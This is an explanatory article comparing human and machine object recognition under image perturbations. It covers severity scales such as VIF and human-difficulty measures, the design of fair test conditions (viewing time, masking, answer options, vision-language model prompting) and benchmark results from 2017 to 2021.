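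Their yardstick is visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the perturbed version. They define the visible change as

v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

so that v is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 when nothing survives. To test a model, they draw settings at random from the whole range of a perturbation, apply them, calculate v for each resulting picture and work out the model's accuracy at each value of v. Through these points they fit a smooth curve that can only fall. The area under the curve from v = 0 to v = 1 is the model's average accuracy, with every degree of visible change counting equally. If the random settings happen to produce many pictures near v = 0.7 and few near 0.2, the curve is less certain at 0.2, but the average doesn't tilt towards 0.7. A plain average over all test images, as in ImageNet-C, would.

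To measure how much of the range ImageNet-C covers, Shen and colleagues divided the 0-to-1 scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. Across the nine perturbations they checked, ImageNet-C's coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. Their own images covered at least 87% of the range for seven of the nine, and their lowest coverage was 59%, for shot noise. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise set has almost no images with v below 0.5, so a score on it mostly measures performance under heavy noise.

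The range missing from ImageNet-C changed how some models ranked. A network trained only on pictures with artificially altered textures did better on ImageNet-C's noise than a version also trained on ordinary photographs, but worse over the full range. Two versions of another network performed almost equally on ImageNet-C but clearly differed on the continuous scale.

To measure human performance, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants did the task that Geirhos and colleagues had used, with the same 16 categories and brief viewing time. They gave about 70,000 answers on perturbed pictures and 50,000 on originals, or roughly 16 answers per person. In the original laboratory experiments, by contrast, a handful of people answered many questions each. The larger sample gives a good estimate of the average person's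 performance but little information about any individual.

With a human curve and a model curve on the same axis, the researchers calculated two indices. The first is the share of the area under the human curve that the model also reaches:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

The first index, HMRI, equals 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every severity. The second, MRSI, is the area between the two accuracy curves where the model's is higher, divided by the total area under the model's curve. Using two indices keeps a lead at one severity from cancelling a deficit at another. For a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network, median blur gave an average accuracy of 53%, an HMRI of 0.635 and an MRSI of 0. These figures imply an average human accuracy of about 84%.

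None of the 21 networks, from AlexNet to the large 2023 vision transformer DINOv2, matched human accuracy over the whole range of v. The gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks slightly outperformed people once v passed 0.85. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and machines is larger than earlier work had found.

They attribute this to how much of the severity range each test covers. People lose little accuracy over the milder part of the range and then drop sharply, whereas many networks start to lose accuracy earlier. A test that skips the mild part therefore misses severities at which people do better. In a small experiment consistent with this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on pictures spread over the continuous range, drawn from a sample of about 12,000 images, and its HMRI for median blur rose from 0.635 to 0.828.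 This suggests that some of the gap came from severities missing from the network's earlier training.

The claim about earlier work is weaker than the claim about coverage. It rests mainly on a comparison with a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which used different people and largely different perturbations. A direct test would compare the same people and networks both at ImageNet-C's levels and over the full range. The size of the gap also depends on weighting every value of v equally. Shen and colleagues point out that a tester could choose other weights, for instance to give more weight to heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

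VIF has limits as a common scale too. It compares the two images point by point, so it cannot handle rotation or other changes of geometry. Perturbations that cause the same visible change can also differ in how difficult they are for people. The human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another, and so were those for five kinds of blur. The other perturbations began to lower people's performance at different values of v and lowered it at different rates. For people, then, v = 0.8 is the same severity for Gaussian and uniform noise but a different one for frost. The networks, however, performed better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise above v = 0.8.

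### Human difficulty as the scale

If people's accuracy at a given v varies between perturbations, a tester can use that accuracy as the severity scale. Xu and colleagues did this with existing data from modelvshuman, the collection of laboratory results behind the 2021 study, which used the same 16 categories. They had 65 conditions, each a single perturbation at one level, with four people per condition. They also had 28 human scores on undistorted pictures for reference.

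Accuracies on undistorted pictures bunch together near the top of the range, so Xu and colleagues first convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the ends. They then calculate Glass's delta, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

Δ = (mean logit in the condition − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures)

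The reference logits have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% correct, and a standard deviation of 0.28. In an invented condition, four people score 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. Their logits are 0.85, 1.10, 1.39 and 1.73, with a mean of 1.27. The score is (1.27 − 2.14) / 0.28, or −3.1, which means people found this condition harder than undistorted pictures by about three standard deviations. If all four had performed at chance, 1 in 16, the score would have been −17.3.

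Glass's delta divides the difference between two means by the spread in the reference data alone. A more common formula pools the spread of both groups, which would make a condition in which people differed widely seem milder than it was.

On this scale, a filter that removes coarse shapes and keeps fine detail (high-pass, at setting 1) is about as hard as one that does the reverse (low-pass, at setting 5), though the resulting pictures look very different. The scale also showed that even with the noise set to 0, people did significantly worse than on the reference pictures, which suggests that the pictures in that experiment differed from the originals in some other way.

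Xu and colleagues next looked for natural groups among the scores. They fitted a mixture of bell curves, a method that treats the scores as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates where each one lies. Two standard criteria for choosing the number of groups both favoured four:

- **Reference:** undistorted pictures and a few conditions that people find about as easy.
- **Near:** conditions with a moderate loss of accuracy.
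- **Far:** a transitional zone in which accuracy falls at different rates for different perturbations.
- **Extreme:** conditions in which people perform at chance.

The full labels are near-, far- and extreme-OOD. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, which means unlike some standard set of data. For a model, that set is normally its training images. Nobody can list the images a person has learned from, so the researchers define OOD for people by how much human performance falls. They use these groups to compare the errors of people and models at matched difficulty.

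The extreme group has a clear meaning, since performance in 11 of the 65 conditions was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The border between near and far is less certain. The method finds clusters in whatever conditions it is given, and earlier experimenters had picked these conditions for other reasons. Xu and colleagues attribute the loose shape of the far group to having too few conditions in that range. Adding more might move the border or change the number of groups.

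The small number of observers makes each score uncertain. In the invented condition, replacing the person with 85% with someone with 65% lowers the score from −3.1 to −4.1. Four people can therefore separate easy conditions from hard ones but can't reliably rank two similar conditions. Every new perturbation also needs a new experiment with people, whereas a computer can calculate PSNR or VIF for any picture immediately.

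A severity scale based on human accuracy cannot measure difficulty that affects only machines. An adversarial change that leaves people's accuracy untouched scores near 0, however much it lowers a network's accuracy. The scale also misses the difference between Gaussian and uniform noise, which likewise affects only machines. Because human accuracy defines the scale, it cannot show whether people are more robust to blur than to noise.

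The objection that AlexNet was an arbitrary reference observer can also be raised against using people. People are the obvious reference for studying whether machines fail where people fail. But someone choosing between two models for an automatic camera has less reason to care what people find hard, and may do better to measure severity in the physical units of the camera's own blur and noise.

### Levels at which the answer is gone

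Xu and colleagues leave the extreme group out of their comparisons because a picture that no longer shows what the object is cannot be used to study how an observer recognises objects. Many benchmarks include such pictures in their averages.

In the photo-search test by Chen and colleagues, the score is the percentage of searches in which the first result is correct. Averaged over 16 models, it fell by 0.8 points at level 1, 3.8 at level 2 and 11.2 at level 3. The strongest changes that remove content, which crop the photograph to 40% or shrink it to 4% of its size, lowered the score by 16.3 points. The strongest geometric changes, such as turning the picture upside down, lowered it by 5.2. This difference may not mean that the models handle geometry better, because turning a flower upside down removes none of it, whereas Chen and colleagues report that strong removal or loss of quality can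 make the target itself unrecognisable.

A drop in the score therefore combines the loss that no observer could have avoided with the model's own loss. Suppose that a model scores 80% on clean pictures, and that people can still identify the target in 10% of the most strongly perturbed pictures for one perturbation and 95% for another. If the model kept its 80% accuracy on the pictures that people can still identify and failed on the rest, it would score 8% under the first perturbation and 76% under the second, so drops of 72 and 4 points are unavoidable. If the measured drops are 74 and 24 points, the first perturbation seems three times as damaging, but the model's own share of the drop is 2 points under the first and 20 points under the second.

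Such levels also distort the shape of a curve. Chen and colleagues found that seven of their 15 perturbations, including low light, cropping and defocus blur, did little harm at levels 1 and 2 but a great deal at level 3, a pattern they call cliff behaviour. Their three blur settings were 1, 3.5 and 10 pixels, so the last step was more than twice as large as the one before it. Three levels are too few to show whether the model fails abruptly or the settings jump past the point where the object disappears.

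A tester can check for this by showing people the strongest pictures, with no time limit, and recording how many they can still identify. Their score is a guide rather than a strict limit on what a model can identify, since the best networks in the study by Shen and colleagues did better than people under heavy noise. A strong model provides a second check. In the main results of Chen and colleagues, the best model, Ops-MM-7B, still put a correct item first in 71.0% of searches after the strongest removal of content, against 79.1% on clean photographs. SigLIP-SO400M, an older design, fell from 67.0% to 41.7%. The exact figures are uncertain, because Ops-MM-7B may have matched the background instead of the object, and its clean score is given as 69.6% elsewhere in the same paper. But most of these pictures evidently still contained enough information for a correct search, so much of SigLIP's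 drop was due to the model rather than to missing content.

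## What makes a comparison between people and machines fair?

A human curve depends on how the test is run as well as on the pictures. People usually recognise noisy photographs more often when they can look for two seconds rather than a fifth of a second, and choosing from 16 answers is easier than choosing from 1,000. A machine's score depends on similar details. If a test restricts one observer more than the other, part of the gap between their curves comes from the restriction.

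*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains the problem using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what an observer knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the correct form but has made a slip. Psychologists use the same distinction when they study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They understand something about gravity, but poor control of their hands keeps them from showing it when they handle toys.

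Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never the grammar, so the vocal tract probably wasn't the only difference.

A test can understate a machine in the same way. Networks trained on ImageNet confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as "crossword puzzle". A person would describe black and white bars on a swirling background, but the network can't give that answer. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from ImageNet labels too, people picked the network's label more often than chance. Researchers dispute how much agreement this shows. According to Funke and colleagues' summary of Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), *What do adversarial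 images tell us about human vision?*, the choice of pictures and labels can strongly affect whether people and machines seem to agree.

Tests can also understate what people can do. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used tiny crops of photographs, each showing barely enough of an object to identify it. People could need seconds of viewing to recognise these crops as well as they recognised whole objects in 50 milliseconds. A tester who showed the crops for only 50 milliseconds would have concluded that human vision could not do the task.

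### Five warnings and three experiments

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, give testers this checklist:

1. Isolate the property under study, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the test conditions as similar as possible, and state the differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
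4. Check whether the finding holds for other tasks and other images.
5. Don't assume that a system which succeeds at a task does it the way a person would.

Their closed-contour experiment illustrates the last three points. Each picture showed one main outline, either closed or with a gap, among distracting line fragments, all in black on a grey background. Psychologists think people solve such a task by following the outline as a whole. People chose the closed outline 88.4% of the time, and a ResNet-50 network trained on the task was right 99.95% of the time. The network's high accuracy doesn't by itself show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

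Funke and colleagues then tried the network on 15 variations without retraining it. It still worked on moderately sized curved outlines, but its performance fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour. People shown white lines instead of black ones still scored 90.5%. For most of the other variations, the researchers expected people to do well and reported no measurement in their main text.

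They also trained BagNet-33, a network that can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a whole outline. It still reached almost 90% accuracy. In these pictures, a loose end on a short line usually belonged to an open outline, because the distracting lines were longer. ResNet-50 apparently did not depend on this local clue, since it still succeeded when shorter distracting lines made BagNet-33 fail. The experiment showed that the task can be solved without following the outline, but it did not show how ResNet-50 solved it.

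Another case is judging whether two shapes are the same. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks did this badly, and suggested that feedback processing, such as attention, was probably important for it. Firestone cited the result as a difference that remains in a fair test. People and networks chose between the same two answers, human limitations could not explain why people did better, and even ducklings can learn a similar task. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

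But the networks Kim and colleagues tested had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the same family with 28,000 images. With only 1,000 images, the network did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Firestone knew of this solution and called it inefficient brute force. People and networks still differ in how many examples they need, but that difference is hard to interpret because people come to the test after a lifetime of seeing.

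In the third case, which bears directly on severity, Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, the proportion of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average. For machine vision programs, the drop on the same crops was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses critical features and processes that the programs lacked.

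The crops, however, marked the point where people fail. When Funke and colleagues used BagNet-33 itself to find the smallest crops it could recognise, its drop was 0.99. The size of that drop is not strictly comparable with the human one. It is a fall in the probability the network assigned to the right label, and networks often assign extreme probabilities, whereas the human figure is a fall in the proportion of people who answered correctly. The experiment still shows that the network can fail abruptly, although the earlier test had made this seem peculiar to people. In a severity sweep, a tester who picks levels around the human threshold may likewise miss the level at which a model's accuracy falls.

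### Answer options

The laboratory that produced the 2017 noise curves refined its method in two later studies. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 human answers in twelve experiments. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, added 85,120 from 90 people.

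ImageNet has separate classes for over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people would say "dog" for all of them. Asking them for the breed would test their vocabulary more than their vision. Geirhos and colleagues therefore kept the 16 everyday categories of the 2017 experiment. They did not retrain the networks, which still produced a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they combined these probabilities into 16 scores.

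The method described in 2018 adds up the probabilities of all the classes in a category, which favours categories with many classes. Suppose "dog" covers 100 classes and "keyboard" covers two, and a network is shown a very noisy image of a keyboard. It assigns 0.3% to each dog class and 10% to each keyboard class. The sums are 30% for dog and 20% for keyboard, so the network's answer counts as "dog". Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.3% for dog and 10% for keyboard, so the answer would count as "keyboard".

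Geirhos and colleagues used the average in 2021. In training, a category with 100 classes came up about 50 times as often as one with two, and the network's probabilities reflect this. In the test, all 16 categories are equally common, so dividing each category's total probability by its number of classes removes the imbalance. This correction is optimal if the network's probabilities are accurate, but under heavy noise they may not be. If the network assigned 90% to one of 100 dog breeds, nothing to the other breeds, and 2% to each of two keyboard classes, the averages would be 0.9% for dog and 2% for keyboard, and the answer would be "keyboard".

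### Viewing time and masking

The networks in the 2018 study passed information forward once, from pixels to answer. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones. To limit the effect of this difference on the comparison, Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, too short for a person to look at one part and then another. They then immediately showed a noise mask for another 200 milliseconds. This meaningless pattern, in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, interrupts the brain's processing of the preceding picture.

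The mask limits feedback but may not eliminate it. The time limit also biases the comparison against people, who might recognise more with a longer look, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. When they report that a model exceeds human accuracy, they are comparing it with people who saw each image only briefly.

A 2025 study instead allowed 2.5 seconds, which is long enough for several eye movements and for feedback processing. A short presentation tests whether a network matches the first rapid stage of human recognition. A network could pass that test and still fail to recognise what people can when they have time to look properly, so a claim of "human-level" robustness should always state the viewing time.

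A time limit could also change the shape of the human curve. Extra time helped people a lot with the tiny crops and much less with whole objects. If the same is true of noise, a time limit would reduce people's accuracy slightly on clean pictures and more on degraded ones, which would lower their threshold. The crop experiment doesn't prove this for noise, because a crop removes parts of the object while noise leaves the whole outline in view.

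### Minimum viewing time

A tester can measure how difficult each picture is by sweeping the viewing time and leaving the picture unchanged. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and then had them choose from 50 household objects. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest presentation at which more than half of the viewers identify the object correctly.

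Mayo and colleagues analysed 200,382 answers to 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test collection of objects that people photographed in their homes. Easy pictures tended to show typical examples of an object, while hard ones often had awkward lighting or something blocking the object. Almost 90% of the score on the two benchmarks came from pictures that people find easy. Most models, including some that scored well overall, did much worse on the hard pictures.

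People in the laboratory identified even the hardest pictures almost perfectly after 10 seconds. The definition of minimum viewing time guaranteed some human success, since a picture is assigned 10 seconds only if most online participants recognised it by then. But the laboratory participants were a separate group, so their near-perfect score is still informative.

Minimum viewing time is less precise for individual pictures than for a whole collection, because only seven people saw each picture at each duration. If 70% of all people would recognise a picture at 100 milliseconds, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than four of the seven will recognise it, making the picture appear harder than it is.

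Pictures that people needed to view for longer were also harder for a ResNet-50. The network learned them later in training, settled on its answer in later layers, and could be fooled by smaller adversarial changes. Even so, a statistical model that combined these three properties sorted pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy. Difficulty for people and difficulty for the network are therefore related, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

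### Image size, distance and screen

In many of the 2018 experiments, people saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while standard ImageNet networks receive 224 by 224. People therefore saw a margin that the networks didn't receive, and it may sometimes have contained part of the object. Geirhos and colleagues removed this advantage in 2021 by cropping the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels for both people and networks.

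How large a picture appears to the eye depends on the viewer's distance from the screen, not only on the number of pixels. Fine noise that is visible as individual specks up close blurs together from far away. The eye is also sharp only near the centre of vision, whereas a network can receive the whole picture at the same resolution. In the 2021 study, people sat 107 centimetres from the screen and each picture was about 5.6 centimetres wide, so it covered three degrees of their field of view and stayed near the centre of vision. Online participants sit wherever they like, so Mayo and colleagues had them hold a credit card against the screen to measure the screen's size, and estimated their distance from it by having them locate their blind spot.

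The limits of screens and eyes can also make people appear more robust than they are. Firestone points out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary display, so a person who isn't fooled by them has never seen them. Elsayed and colleagues put a simple model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that could still fool them. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, the attack had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the result briefly tended to call it a dog. The retina's limits therefore accounted for some of the difference between people and networks, though not necessarily all of it.

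### Instructions, practice and motivation

A network always gives an answer, but an unsure person may prefer not to, so Geirhos and colleagues told people to be as accurate as possible and to guess when in doubt. They also checked everyone's eyesight with a letter chart and asked each person to name all 16 categories on the response screen, so that nobody would make errors by misreading a symbol.

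People had 320 practice trials, in which the computer marked the right category after each answer and beeped at mistakes. Without practice, some early errors would come from unfamiliarity with the task. The practice pictures were undistorted and did not appear in the main test, so people learned how to respond without training on the noise or blur itself. The computer gave no trial-by-trial feedback in the main test for the same reason. Researchers cannot control prior exposure as well for a network trained on a huge collection of images from the web, which may already contain similar perturbations.

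Boredom lowers human scores. People in the study earned 10 euros an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to 15 euros that rose with their accuracy. They also saw their score after each block of 80 trials. Online studies need other safeguards, and *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) removed participants who appeared to be cheating, for example by giving the same response to every picture.

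Testers who skip human measurements are likely to overrate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". Critics who find a network's mistake on a blurred picture absurd may be imagining a rested, attentive person with a good view. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about an algorithm's success require rigorous comparison with people on the same task.

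### Observers and pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested only four to ten people in each experiment, but each person gave between 160 and 1,280 answers. So few people may not represent everyone, but psychophysicists often prefer this design to a large online sample like that of Shen and colleagues because experimenters can control the screen, viewing distance and distractions in a laboratory.

Mayo and colleagues compared laboratory and online participants directly. At 17 milliseconds, laboratory participants were only about half as accurate as online ones, probably because slow home monitors kept the picture visible for about twice as long as intended. With 10 seconds to look, laboratory participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate, probably because they had fewer distractions. An online test can therefore overstate human accuracy at short viewing times and understate it at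 long ones.

All observers should also see the same pictures. In the 2018 study, different people saw different pictures, which allowed a comparison of average accuracy but could not show whether two observers failed on the same pictures. The 2021 study repeated the experiments and showed several people the same pictures, so it was also possible to measure how much people agree with one another. That level of agreement is a standard for judging how well a model agrees with people.

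A fair experiment can still produce a summary score that favors one side. The 2021 benchmark leaves out conditions in which people average below 20% correct, much as Xu and colleagues left out their extreme group. For uniform noise, this removes the levels 0.6 and 0.9. The exclusion makes sense for comparing errors, but when comparing accuracy it discards levels at which a model might beat people, as Shen and colleagues' best networks did.

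### Vision-language models

A vision-language model that answers in words needs instructions, as a person does. The simplest fair prompt gives it the same 16 categories the people had, the same request for one answer and the same instruction to guess. Wording can still affect the score, so a tester should try several reasonable prompts on separate practice pictures, choose one before the sweep and use it at every severity. Choosing the prompt that scores best on the test pictures would give the model an advantage the people didn't have.

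A question with a free answer doesn't suggest the object's name, but someone then has to decide whether "wolf" counts as a dog or "vehicle" as a truck. The tester needs to set these rules in advance and apply them to people's answers as well as the model's. A forced choice from a fixed list is easier to score and has a known chance level, though a model may favour the first option listed. Mayo and colleagues shuffled their 50 options for people on every trial, and a tester can do the same in a model's prompt.

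Refusals can change the whole curve. Suppose a model sees 100 pictures at each of three noise levels, with 16 possible answers, and sometimes replies that it cannot tell:

| Noise | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy if refusals are errors | Accuracy if refusals are left out | Accuracy if refusals count as random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Medium | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 71% | 52% |
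| High | 8 | 12 | 80 | 8% | 40% | 13% |

In this invented example, leaving out refusals makes the model look far more robust, because it answers only the pictures that are easiest for it, while people who were told to guess had to answer the hard ones too. Counting refusals as errors is stricter but may understate what the model could have recognised. The best remedy is to require a guess and report how many refusals remain at each severity level. In a real application, though, "I cannot tell" may be better than a wrong answer, so the refusal rate is worth plotting as a separate curve.

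A commercial provider may shrink a picture before the model processes it, which can change the severity of the perturbation. For example, averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. A tester who set the noise to 0.2 would then be testing the model at about 0.1, while people saw the full 0.2. The tester can prevent this by shrinking the clean picture to a size the provider leaves alone and then adding the noise. If the provider doesn't disclose its processing, an open model that the tester runs directly is safer.

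When a model's answers vary between runs, one answer per picture most closely matches a person who answers once. Taking the majority of ten answers may raise the model's score, so the fair human equivalent would be ten answers from the same person or a vote among ten people, depending on the claim. The argument for 200 milliseconds depends on the network passing information forward only once, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes out a chain of reasoning first, let alone a system that can enlarge part of the picture and look again. People with ample time are a more natural comparison for such systems.

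A provider can also change a model without changing its name. If this happens during a sweep, a drop in performance at high severity may come from the new version rather than the perturbation. Testers should record the exact version and the dates, test the severities in mixed order, and repeat some clean pictures at the end to check whether the model has changed. An old human curve can still be compared with a new model if the pictures and instructions are unchanged, but the old model's results may not apply to the new one.

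### Should the conditions match at all?

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, note that people compare human and machine perception for different purposes. Some want to know whether a machine has reached human-level performance, while others want to know which aspects of perception the two share. The best conditions for one purpose can be poor for the other.

The case for matching conditions is strongest when the claim concerns mechanism. If people have more time, a different list of answers and a larger picture than the machine, nobody can tell whether a gap in performance comes from those differences or from the way they see. Funke and colleagues therefore want conditions to be as close as possible. Firestone agrees that testers must take constraints into account, but thinks identical conditions are sometimes wrong. Psychologists comparing rats with human adults, for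 example, don't reward the rats with money. Selecting crops separately for people and networks follows the same principle, because the pictures differ so that the task can be equivalent.

A matched test, however, may describe a situation that never arises outside the laboratory. A factory choosing between an inspector and a camera system needs to know how well the inspector does with normal lighting and time, and how well the system does at full resolution. The system would not be shown to be good enough by beating someone who sees each part for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise. The matching is also incomplete, because no mask gives a person the visual experience of a network.

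Defenders of a model may also blame each failure on yet another constraint. Firestone replies that each time a tester removes a constraint and the difference remains, a superficial explanation becomes less likely. This is reasonable, but the conclusion can be provisional, because his own example of same-different judgments concerned small networks and a larger one did much better. Tests under normal conditions, by contrast, can show that one observer does better but not why, and testers can choose "normal" conditions that favour either side.

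A tester can measure people's performance with both brief and unlimited viewing. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed pictures of objects to 12 people for 40 milliseconds each and to another 12 for 150 milliseconds, with a mask after each picture. All 24 then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took 2.0 seconds on average. The difference between the two rounds estimates the effect of extra time, but some of the improvement could come from having seen the pictures before, as the study acknowledges. The labels were also on the screen from the start in the second round. A better design would show the labels at the same point in both conditions. Each person would see half the pictures briefly and the other half without a time limit, with the halves swapped for the next person.

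## At what severity do people and machines fail?

In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people tolerated far more noise than VGG-16. In 2021, the best networks were more accurate than people under noise, at least when people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. People have kept their lead longer under strong blur.

### Blur and noise in 2017

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 on photographs of ten dog breeds. They blurred some photographs at five levels (standard deviation 2 to 10 pixels) and added noise to others at five levels (standard deviation 40 to 200 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale). They set the noise range this high because people in a pilot run still recognised most of the dogs at 100. The 15 participants worked online, had no time limit and could look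 at labelled example photographs while deciding.

People and networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but people did much better on blurred or noisy ones, even compared with networks trained on the same kind of perturbation. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, whereas networks lost it faster under noise. The choice of blur and noise levels can't explain this reversal, since people and networks were tested at the same levels.

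The order of testing probably inflated some of the scores. Dodge and Karam showed each picture first at its strongest perturbation. If the observer identified the breed, they assumed the observer would also get every milder version right, and didn't test those. If the observer got it wrong, they showed a milder version later. One lucky guess at the strongest level therefore counted as a correct answer at all five levels. With ten breeds, an observer who always guessed at random would score 10% at the strongest level but 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) at the mildest.

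The networks went through the same procedure but may have gained less from it. Under strong perturbation, the networks trained only on clean pictures gave most pictures the same one or two labels, so they were likely to repeat a wrong answer instead of guessing afresh. A person who noticed a picture coming back could also infer that their previous answer was wrong. These differences may explain some of the human lead at mild levels, but none of it at the strongest level, where every observer had only one try.

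### Twelve perturbations in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues tested a wider range of perturbations in 2018, comparing people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. The size of the human lead depended on the perturbation:

| Result | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| People and networks about equal | Greyscale, false colours |
| People slightly ahead | Low contrast, power equalisation, phase noise |
| People clearly ahead | Uniform noise, low-pass filtering (blur), high-pass filtering, rotation, three "eidolon" distortions |

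Power equalisation gives every picture the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail. Phase noise randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture, and eidolon distortions displace parts of the picture so that it looks smeared.

For the noise test, Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding noise, so even the pictures at a noise setting of 0 had been altered. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues found low human scores even at that setting. The curve therefore measures tolerance of noise in pictures that are already low-contrast.

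As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. An accuracy curve doesn't show this difference. An observer who calls every picture a bottle and one who spreads random guesses over all 16 categories both score 6.25%.

### Thresholds for coarse and fine detail

Thresholds measure the size of the human lead. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, fitted Weibull curves to the answers of 14 people and four convolutional networks and took the point of 80% correct as the threshold. The task was to classify photographs as showing an animal or a vehicle, so guessing would score 50%. People saw each of the 576 photographs once, for 0.8 seconds. The networks had extra training on 3,130 clean pictures of animals and vehicles.

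The researchers removed fine detail with a low-pass filter or coarse shapes with a high-pass filter. They measured the cutoff in cycles per image, the number of light-and-dark alternations that fit across the picture. They also scrambled the pictures' phase, from 0% (the original) to 100% (pure noise).

Their low-pass threshold was 3.43 for people, 4.14 to 4.38 for three of the networks and 5.12 for AlexNet. De Cesarei and colleagues give no unit for these values, but they fit the cutoffs in the experiment if they are base-2 logarithms of cycles per image. On that reading, 3.43 means 2^3.43, or about 11 cycles. The table converts both filters in this way:

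| Observer | Low-pass threshold (lower is better) | High-pass threshold (higher is better) | Phase scrambling (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 cycles | 65 cycles | 58% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 cycles | 13 cycles | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 cycles | 11 cycles | 42% |
| VGG-16 | 21 cycles | 14 cycles | 37% |
| AlexNet | 35 cycles | 11 cycles | 34% |

People still got 80% correct when low-pass filtering removed everything finer than 11 cycles, while the three better networks needed detail up to 18 to 21 cycles. The gap was much wider for high-pass filtering. People still got 80% correct when the filter removed everything coarser than 65 cycles, but the networks fell below 80% once it removed everything coarser than 11 to 14 cycles.

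In ordinary photographs, coarse patterns have much more contrast than fine ones, and De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that training on such pictures had led the networks to make too little use of fine detail. They therefore evened out the contrast between coarse and fine patterns in all the pictures, a step called whitening, then retrained and retested the networks. The high-pass thresholds of the three better networks rose to between 36 and 38 cycles, much closer to the human 65, but their low-pass thresholds got worse, at 24 to 34 cycles. A network's threshold thus depends on how the tester prepares the pictures as well as on the network's design. The second comparison is between networks tested on whitened pictures and people tested on ordinary ones. The researchers justify this by arguing that the human visual system does its own whitening at an early stage.

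The study appeared in 2021, but its networks all date from 2012 to 2017 and were trained mostly on ImageNet. Results for newer models appeared the same year.

### Larger training sets in 2021

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twenty-four were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differed in training method, architecture or number of training pictures, which ranged from about one million to almost one billion.

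Changing the training method alone helped little. The eight self-supervised models, which had learned from pictures without labels, did about as well as the standard networks. Three versions of one of them, SimCLR, did much better under uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. But standard networks trained on pictures altered in the same ways as SimCLR's did just as well, so the absence of labels wasn't the reason. Adversarial training, which uses images designed to fool the network, made things worse. Stronger adversarial training led to a greater loss of accuracy under random degradation, and turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop.

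The design of the network mattered more. Vision transformers trained on one million pictures did better than standard convolutional networks, and ViT-L, trained on 14 million, was more accurate than people, on average, across the 17 sets.

The number of training pictures had the largest effect. Three families of convolutional networks, BiT-M (trained on 14 million pictures), Noisy Student (300 million) and SWSL (940 million), outperformed a vision transformer trained on one million. Noisy Student beat people by a wide margin overall. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million pictures with text from the web, came close to human accuracy.

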